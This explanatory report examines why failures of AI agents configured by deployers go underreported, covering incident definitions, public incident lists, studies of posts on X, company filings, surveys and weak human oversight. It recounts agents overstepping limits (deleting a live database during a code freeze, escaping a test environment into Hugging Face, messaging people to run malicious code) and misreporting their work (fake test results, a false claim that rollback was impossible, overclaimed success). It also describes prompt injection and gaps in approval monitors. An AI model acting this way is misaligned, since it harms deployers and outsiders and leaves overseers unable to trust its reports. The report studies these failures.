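# Underreporting of incidents involving AI agents configured by their deployers

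## What is a deployer-configured AI agent, and what counts as an incident?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. An agent can act on its own output directly, whereas a person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer.

The companies and individuals who run agents decide much of what those agents can do. They can give an agent passwords, connect it to new tools and turn off the requirement that a person approve each action. When the agent deletes the wrong files or emails the wrong customer, the person who set it up is often the only one who can find out, and may have little reason to tell anyone. Underreporting is the gap between the failures that happen and those that outsiders can learn about. It matters because buyers, insurers, regulators and developers judge how far to trust agents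 partly by the failures they hear about.

A small online shop might use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to maintain its website. Anthropic is then the provider, the company that supplies the model or the agent product. The shop is the deployer, which configures the agent and runs it for its own purposes. The shop's customers are outsiders. They didn't choose the agent and probably don't know it exists, but it may be able to reach the database that holds their addresses and orders. A person who runs Claude Code alone on a laptop is also a deployer. If one firm builds an agent product on another firm's model, both firms are providers. Providers and US agencies often call the deployer an "operator".

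### What a deployer can change

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action by hand, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents. The shop's developer can make these settings much looser or tighter.

The developer first writes instructions, such as a standing note that the agent should work only on the test copy of the website. An instruction works only as far as the model follows it, and the rest of the software may not enforce it. The developer then connects tools that give the agent new abilities, such as querying databases or sending email.

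Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) determine what the agent can reach with those tools. A mistaken deletion in the test database would set the shop back an hour, but the same mistake with a key to the live database would delete customers' orders. If that key is the developer's own, the database log will probably attribute the deletion to the developer. Deployers often widen access in the middle of a task. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code stops work on its own, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access. A user in a hurry can grant the access so that work resumes.

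The developer can limit the agent's network access to a short list of approved addresses or open it to the whole internet. Finally, the developer can keep all the approval prompts, approve some types of command in advance, or approve everything, so that the agent runs without waiting for anyone.

Unlocking is a deployer's choice to give an agent permissions that are off by default, or to remove a required human approval. The risk of each setting depends on the others. Automatic approval is fairly harmless for an agent that holds only a test key and has no route to the internet. If the same agent has a live key, removing the approval prompt may remove the last safeguard between a bad command and customers' data.

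### How often users approve everything

Anthropic measured how often Claude Code users switch to full automatic approval during a session, which is one continuous piece of work with the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as growing trust, and adds that some of it may be people adjusting a cautious default to their taste. Another possible reason is that the heaviest users were more willing to trust the agent from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day.

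The same experienced users also interrupt the agent more, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though as Anthropic notes, harder tasks would also bring more interruptions. Users can only interrupt when they are watching, and an average over all turns doesn't show which sessions they watched.

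Anthropic could see less of what agents did when customers built them themselves. It had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a piece of code, that customers' software had requested through Anthropic's public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude judged each call on its own. Anthropic found that it tended to see human involvement where there was none, but some customers will also have had safeguards that no single call would reveal.

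Anthropic's more recent *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 but did not repeat the auto-approval count. It found that each user prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100, and that a typical session had about four such rounds. Somebody who approved every action by hand would therefore face about forty approval requests per session, which largely explains why people turn them off. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. When a script starts the agent, nobody is there to approve each action, so the share of all agent work that runs without step-by-step approval could well be higher than the interactive figures suggest.

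Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers a later checkpoint, the review of finished code before it joins a project. Of 230 agent-written changes that went into sizeable public projects between 7 May and 5 June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and an author may have read the code carefully without leaving a record. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence from Claude Code that a good deal of agent work passes without a second person looking at it.

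### Incidents, hazards and near misses

To count failures, people first have to agree on what a failure is. The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

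- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda define AI incidents broadly. They count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so a shop that loses a day's orders has had an AI incident even if nobody else suffers. They also count harm from unintentional misuse and explicitly name agentic systems. So a deployer who sets an agent up badly cannot argue that the event falls outside the definition because the model worked as designed.

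An AI hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. Hazards also include standing conditions. An agent with a live database key and no approval prompts might be a hazard for as long as it has that access, and if it drafts a deletion command that the database happens to reject, that event is a near miss. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept both definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* as the basis for a reporting format that any country could adopt.

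A definition based on harm largely leaves out agents that ignore their limits without causing harm. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) filled that gap with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that includes advice on reporting.

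"Super intelligence" in that title means AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to use the new term in official communications. It covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes humans at practically everything, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of the confusion. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, and some were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Anyone searching US records for agent failures now has to search for both terms.

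NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the definition does not require harm to an outside party. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outside parties. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

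The word "uninstructed" excludes many failures, because an action counts as instructed if either the operator or an attacker directed it. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. If hidden text makes the shop's agent send its database key to a stranger, the agencies do not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident. A commentary in the National Law Review describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That test makes sense for AI companies that want to learn how their models behave when no attacker is involved. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that it may also apply to deployers. But the test is too narrow for counting failures in everyday use. The co-founder of a security company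 made this complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, where he also objected that the guidance does not address the outsiders whom agents harm. He sells security services, but the shop's customers would surely agree that a leak of their addresses should count whether or not an attacker caused it.

Unlocking an agent also makes it harder to decide what counts as a control incident. The controls are largely the settings described above, since the agencies advise operators to restrict an agent's access, tools and network connections and to spell out the bounds of its task. Once a deployer has removed most of them, the agent has few rules left to violate. If the shop gave its agent full rights over the live database and the agent deletes the orders table, which nobody had mentioned, it has overridden no explicit rule. The deletion is a control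 incident only if someone accepts that "don't delete the orders" was an implicit policy. The most permissive deployers may therefore have the fewest events that count as control incidents.

In this section's working definition, an incident is an event in which a deployed agent's action caused harm or broke a limit its deployer had set, whether or not an attacker prompted it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, because something stopped it or because it had no harmful effect. If the agent broke a limit, the event is an incident even if no harm followed. Four invented events at the shop show where the definitions differ.

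| Event | OECD definitions | US guidance | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| With full permissions, the agent deletes customer orders that nobody asked it to delete | Incident | Control incident, if an implicit policy forbade it | Incident |
| Told to stay in one folder, the agent edits a security setting elsewhere, without harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Control incident, if significant | Incident |
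| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent leak a key, and a thief uses it | Incident | Outside the definition | Incident |
| The agent proposes a damaging command and a person refuses it at the prompt | Hazard (near miss) | Near-miss, if the risk was foreseeable | Near miss |

### How a failure becomes known

Suppose the agent deletes the orders, much as a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database in 2025. Four steps have to happen before anyone outside the shop can learn from the failure.

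The incident has to leave a record, in a log, in a backup or at least as visibly missing data, and it may not always do so. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists among the workshop's findings that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture unauthorised agent actions.

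Someone then has to notice. Approval prompts help because they show a person the action before it happens, and a deployer who removes them is relying on somebody to look later. Even a company with specialist staff can be slow to notice. Anthropic has said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. The first person to notice may also be someone outside the deployer's organization, such as a customer whose parcel never arrives.

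Next, someone has to trace the damage to the agent. Missing orders look much the same whether an agent, a developer or a faulty disk removed them, and a log entry under the developer's name makes the developer look responsible for what the agent did. Rerunning the task may not reveal the cause, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, as participants at the NIST workshop pointed out.

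Last, someone who knows about the incident has to tell an outsider, not just a colleague, in a form the outsider can use, such as a report to the provider, an entry in a public database, or a notice to a regulator.

The reporting probability, written r, is the chance that a given failure gets all the way through. It is the product of four conditional probabilities, where the bar stands for "given":

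r = P(record) × P(noticed | record) × P(traced | record, noticed) × P(told | record, noticed, traced)

With invented numbers, purely for illustration, let 80% of failures leave a record. Someone notices half of those, traces half of the noticed ones to the agent, and reports a quarter of the traced ones:

r = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05

Out of 1,000 failures, 800 leave a record, people notice 400, trace 200 and report 50. No single step loses an extreme share of the failures, but only one in twenty is reported. Even if deployers reported every failure they traced, r, the share of failures reported, would rise only to 0.2. The other four in five would stay hidden because nobody knew there was anything to report.

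The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps are not independent. At the shop, one developer may have granted the live key and turned off the prompts, and may also be the only person who reads the logs. If careless, that developer is less likely to notice an incident or trace it, and if afraid of blame, may not look very hard.

A single r is also an average over very different failures. An agent that wipes the order table stops the shop within minutes, so people investigate, while one that rounds every refund down by a few pence could go unnoticed for a year. Reports will therefore overrepresent obvious failures relative to subtle ones. Near misses will be even scarcer, because by definition they leave little damage to find.

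## How many agent failures reach a public record?

Several organisations keep public lists of AI agent failures, and in 2026 their totals ranged from 44 to 487. No source, including these lists, measures how many failures happen. The compilers looked for different kinds of event in different places, so adding or averaging their totals would be meaningless.

### What the lists count

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest public record of agent failures, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, academic papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they kept 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needs a source they could open and a word-for-word quotation from it. The count excludes another 52 leads that failed this test.

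Fewer than half of the 487 records are cases of an agent doing harm. Of the total, 199 describe product weaknesses that someone found and disclosed responsibly, and 86 describe researchers' demonstrations. Only five of those 285 involved a real consequence for a real party. The other 202 records describe attacks or attempted attacks in the wild (110) and failures with no attacker (92), and 179 of them involved real harm.

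The registry also covers self-steering physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and people who acted on bad AI output. Excluding those leaves 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Somebody suffered real harm in 81 of them, and Kumar and colleagues' published breakdown shows that 34 of the 81 involved no attacker. Those 34 are the closest public equivalents of the shop whose agent deletes customers' orders unasked. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what they collect and how they label it.

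METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, keeps a much narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, and METR scores each for how far the agent knowingly overreached and how much it hid. An agent that wipes a database through an honest misunderstanding is not included, however much damage it does. METR intends to add cases as it finds them, but the total was still 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

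Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend. On 30 October 2026, it listed 59 publicly reported incidents, all between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

The Orca AI Incident Archive has many more entries (354 on 23 September 2026), but only 138 of them are incidents, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). The rest are research (85), policy developments (70), vulnerabilities (46) and threat reports (15). The compilers confirmed real harm in 127 entries. They filed 55 under the use of stolen credentials to use up somebody else's AI allowance, where the AI may have worked properly, and only 25 under agents running out of control.

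PointGuard AI (2026), another security company, announced a tracker with nearly 80 "significant" incidents, including vulnerabilities that had only been demonstrated. It claimed that more than half had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, but the announcement is dated 18 February, the 49th day of the year.

| List | Entries | Date of count | What an entry can be | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
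| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | 5 September 2026 | Harm, attempted attack, vulnerability or demonstration | Kumar and colleagues |
| Orca AI Incident Archive | 354 | 23 September 2026 | Incident, vulnerability, research, threat report or policy development | Mynavi News |
| PointGuard AI tracker | Nearly 80 | 18 February 2026 | Security incident or demonstrated vulnerability | PointGuard AI |
| Manifold Security ledger | 59 | 30 October 2026 | Harmful agent action that the operator did not intend | IT Brew |
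| METR list | 44 | Mid-2026 | Agent knowingly acting against its user's intention | METR |

The number of incidents a database records depends on how its compilers search as well as what they search for. In 2025, Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* compared two older databases that cover AI incidents in general. The AI Incident Database had compiled 1,140 incidents in total, while the OECD's tracker, which is mostly automated and also includes hazards, was adding about 330 reports a month. At that pace, the OECD's tracker would collect 1,140 reports in about three and a half months.

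A few very active publishers can also affect how many incidents are recorded. One independent research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so failures that people discussed only in Japanese or Portuguese probably had less chance of being included.

Counts of recent incidents are too low because companies take time to disclose them. In Manifold's ledger, the median delay from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A total compiled in October therefore misses many of the summer's failures, including some that companies will later disclose.

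### Many of the best-known cases come from AI laboratories

METR's 44 cases came almost entirely from the companies that build AI models and from its own tests. It took 18 from its own evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment shared the last two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 cases Anthropic and OpenAI published happened during real use rather than in tests, but none of the 44 came from an ordinary business reporting what its own agent had done.

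Even METR's list of cases from its own tests is incomplete. METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and, after a quick review, listed the 18 it found most interesting, fewer than one in five. It also warns that companies may have missed, or kept quiet about, much more severe incidents.

The most prominent case of 2026 also came from a laboratory. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, looking for answers to the cybersecurity challenges that OpenAI had set. OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, and the victim was a technology company with security staff.

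Two more disclosures followed within a fortnight. Anthropic said that its agents had reached real systems at three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then reported that an agent had invented accounts and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that all three events arose in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive settings, and none in ordinary commercial use. The Institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards to see what it could do. A business might configure an agent in a similar way, but the Institute's staff were running an experiment and expected to examine the results.

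By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had together disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation, by TechRadar's count. The article's author, who sells security services, estimates the real number at more than 80, based on his own tally of lab reports and documented instances. About half reached an outside party.

Failures at laboratories are more likely to become public because laboratories run agents under observation, employ people to read the transcripts and publish long documents about their models. A small business does none of this, so the public record is not evidence that most failures happen at laboratories. The Agent Incident Registry depends less on the big laboratories, but more than half of its records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, and none of its four classes separates out failures that deployers reported themselves.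 The registry includes Replit's deletion of a live database, which became known because a user complained on X.

Public records also contain little information about how the agent was configured. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool access for any of their 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources don't describe how the safeguards performed. Manifold found that only 12% of the disclosures in its ledger included the exact model and version, and 24% included a full explanation of the root cause. So nobody can use these lists to count even the public failures that involved an unlocked agent.

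### What users post on X

Ordinary users do report failures, but often as screenshots on social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for such reports in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the work. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. That wider category covers many of the breaches of an agent's limits that make an event an incident.

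The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word for misbehaviour or for a reaction such as shock, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, then removed 94.6% of the 3,391,950 posts, most of which were irrelevant. The study's headline figure counts the remaining 183,420 posts as "transcripts", but at this stage they were only posts that might show AI misbehaviour.

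Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including the text in its images, and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, normally a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looked more like misalignment or concealment than an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Many of these incidents could have happened in the shop example. One agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction and wrote a file anyway. In the highest-scoring incident, the only one to get 8, the maintainer of a popular software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Some of the 698 incidents involve chatbots instead of agents,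 including one that assured a user for months that non-existent staff were reviewing his edits.

The classification is the weakest part of the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested Claude's classifications on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, Claude's agreement with the experts' joint score was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. That is a good result, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts partly because they contained clear examples, and the real task was to find about one relevant post in every 200.

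When incidents are this rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just one irrelevant post in 400, the 183,420 posts would produce about 460 false incidents, roughly half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't rule out an error rate that low. The threshold also matters. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left 182.

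The method also leaves out real failures. Claude had instructions to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which is sensible for a study of scheming but would exclude many agents that made ordinary mistakes.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that reacted negatively to AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI going wrong doesn't fully explain the increase. People may also have used agents more. OpenClaw, popular open-source software for running agents, came out in November 2025, and new coding models followed through the winter. If use rose fivefold, the failure rate per session need not have changed. Agents also leave command-line records that make good screenshots, so a shift from chatbots to agents could by itself have raised the share of posts with clear evidence.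 Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish more misbehaviour from more use or a change in what people post.

People who post about agent failures on X are unrepresentative of the people who run agents. X has many technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and few users would post a dull failure. Employees may have to keep transcripts confidential, and less technical users may not recognise that anything unusual has happened. For these reasons, Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, by an amount they can't estimate. Their strongest evidence of a gap is that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, had only a small fraction of the incidents they found. The exact number of false positives matters less for this comparison than for the total, because even 182 incidents from five months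 on one website would be a lot for a news-based database to miss.

### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must publish annual and quarterly reports and notices of certain important events. An agent failure could in principle appear in these filings even if the company never reported it to an incident database. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often known AI incidents appear there.

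The AI Incident Database held 1,597 records on 27 July 2026, of which 1,389 were dated 2019 or later. The researchers were able to match 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307. For each matched incident, the researchers read what the company filed in the following 12 months.

Only seven of the 307 incidents were identifiable from the companies' filings. Companies specifically described four, and for the other three they disclosed a legal consequence without describing the incident. These seven tended to involve large costs or formal proceedings, such as reported impacts of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit Cruise. For 278 of the other 300, the filings gave only general warnings that AI might cause harm, without disclosing that it already had.

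This is weaker evidence of concealment than it appears, because companies don't have to disclose every failure in their filings. Under securities law, disclosure depends mainly on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. An incident that hurts a few users may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla say their result does not show that any company broke the law. Only two of the 42 most severe incidents appeared in filings. They detected no effect of severity on disclosure, but with seven disclosures in total, they could have missed a moderate one.

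The study also covers AI incidents of every kind, including those involving self-driving cars and social media, so it can't give a reporting rate for agents. All 307 of its incidents were already public, but if companies rarely mention failures that the press has covered, their filings are probably a poor place to look for failures that nobody else knows about. Small deployers don't appear at all. Chincholikar and Chawla had to drop 243 incidents because the companies were private, and an incident at the online shop would be excluded for the same reason.

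### What deployers say in surveys

Anonymous surveys, which let deployers admit failures without naming themselves, produce much larger figures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and 65% said their organisation had had at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling what agents can access, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

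Neither the press release nor the summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) defines "incident". Respondents may have counted an agent that broke its limits, an attacker who stole an agent's password, or an employee who pasted confidential data into the wrong tool. The survey's percentages for consequences apply to organisations that had an incident, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Of those organisations, 61% had data exposed, and the press release adds that 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money.

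According to the press release, no respondent reported zero material business impact. This is surprising, since many failures do no damage. Respondents may have counted only events that hurt them, or the question may have made "no impact" an awkward answer. Either way, the 65% probably leaves out near misses and cases where an agent exceeded its limits without causing harm.

In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The 445 respondents answered in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write it.

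Only 8% of those respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions. Zenity's chief executive took this to mean that violations were routine for "9 in 10 organizations", though the announcement says that 53% had experienced them. The remaining 39% may include people who suspect violations but have never confirmed one, since only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

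Other vendors' polls give similar or higher figures. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* takes that figure from a poll of cybersecurity leaders by ServiceNow, a software company that also promotes tools for governing agents. The same article cites a survey by the security firm Salt Labs in which nearly half of respondents had seen an agent do something unintended or unauthorised. All four companies benefit if buyers believe agent failures are common. This is a reason to be careful with an undefined word in a question that a vendor helped to write, though it doesn't make the answers false. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more willing to answer a survey about them.

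A rough comparison with the Agent Incident Registry still suggests a large gap. If each of the 418 respondents worked for a different organisation, 65% means about 272 organisations had an incident in a single year. The registry has 140 records since 2022 of real harm involving a generative AI system, whether the system acted, was the target or gave bad advice. Even if all 140 incidents had happened in that one year, each at a different one of the 272 organisations, nearly half of the organisations would have had no incident on the public record.

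The true share is probably much higher, because the 418 respondents are a tiny fraction of the organisations that run agents. The comparison would be invalid only if most respondents had used "incident" for events that wouldn't count as real harm in the registry. This is possible, because nobody defined the term.

Surveys can't be used to estimate how many failures this gap represents, because an organisation with one incident and an organisation with 500 both count once. Anonymity helps only with the last of the four steps, telling an outsider. A respondent still can't report a deletion that nobody noticed, or one that the company blamed on a developer.

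## Why do deployers fail to notice that an agent has done harm?

A deployer can notice a harmful action while the agent is working, in the agent's final report, in the logs, or when the damage turns up. Few people watch the agent work once approval prompts are turned off, and the other three ways of noticing harm are less reliable than they seem.

### Nobody watches the agent work

Agents without approval prompts can work while their users sleep. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a company whose research agents run overnight and hand engineers code to review in the morning. Reviewing the code doesn't show an engineer everything the agent did to produce it. If an agent emptied a shared folder to make room for its test files, the code could still look perfect.

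Agents commonly run without permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer.

Until August 2026, users had to opt in to running Claude Code without step-by-step approval. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. New users on these plans can therefore let the agent work unwatched without changing any settings.

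The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode stops many harmful actions, but nobody is told about the ones it wrongly lets through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test is therefore little guide to how well the check catches overreach that people don't recognise, which is where deployers need it most.

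Auto mode can hide near misses too. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user. If it finds another way, a user who isn't watching may never learn what it first tried. At Gusto, one of the companies Anthropic describes, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Some of those blocks will be false alarms, but the rest are near misses that a person may never have seen.

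### People approve actions without reading them

Approval prompts don't guarantee that anyone is paying attention. Anthropic reported in its article on how it built auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are routine, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. The 93% figure therefore isn't enough by itself to support the conclusion of Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, that human approval has become a formality. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests people do read when they have something substantial to judge, though a user can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job differently.

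A research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with an AI agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

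The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than the owner of a live database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic also wanted to show that its automatic check beats human approval, and it reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an independent commentary, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wants outsiders to confirm Anthropic's claims about resisting attackers but agrees that confirmation fatigue is real. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

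Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is weak because an AI model did the grading and people may choose different modes for different work. In the manual sessions, either a person approved the harmful action or a standing rule allowed it.

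An unread approval can also mislead whoever investigates later, because the record shows that a person authorised the command. If the shop's developer approved a deletion without reading it, a colleague checking the log would reasonably assume that the developer intended it.

### The agent's own report is wrong

Many users rely on what the agent tells them it did. The best-documented case of this going wrong is from July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted a live database.

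Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people building software businesses, began building an app with Replit's agent on 10 July. He doesn't write code, so he instructed the agent in plain English and tested the app by clicking around it. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), which retells Lemkin's posts on X day by day, reports that by 13 July the agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten the database without asking. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had misreported a test.

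Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit's software had no way to enforce the freeze. Replit also used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The agent could therefore reach the live records without anyone at SaaStr having knowingly allowed it.

On 18 July, the database was empty. Lemkin found this out when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. At first he suspected the agent but was not sure. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces a post in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now".

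He then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database during the freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent replied that it had and listed the losses as records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation deserves little weight, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not it is true.

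The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and the company began separating test databases from live ones. SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged it if he had known what he knows now.

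The deletion was easy to see because the app was built around a list of contacts, and the list was empty. The agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible left no visible sign, so Lemkin could only discover it by trying one. He was also unusually attentive, putting more than 100 hours into the project and spending much of that time checking for faults. A user who accepted the agent's messages without checking them would have kept the invented test results and lost the data for good.

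Inaccurate self-reporting is a common kind of agent failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which it made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour found. Adding more agents can make reports even less reliable. The same paper quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them.

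*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. In every case, a user challenged the claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. The collection therefore can't include false claims that users believed, such as an untrue report that all tests passed.

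### The logs name a person

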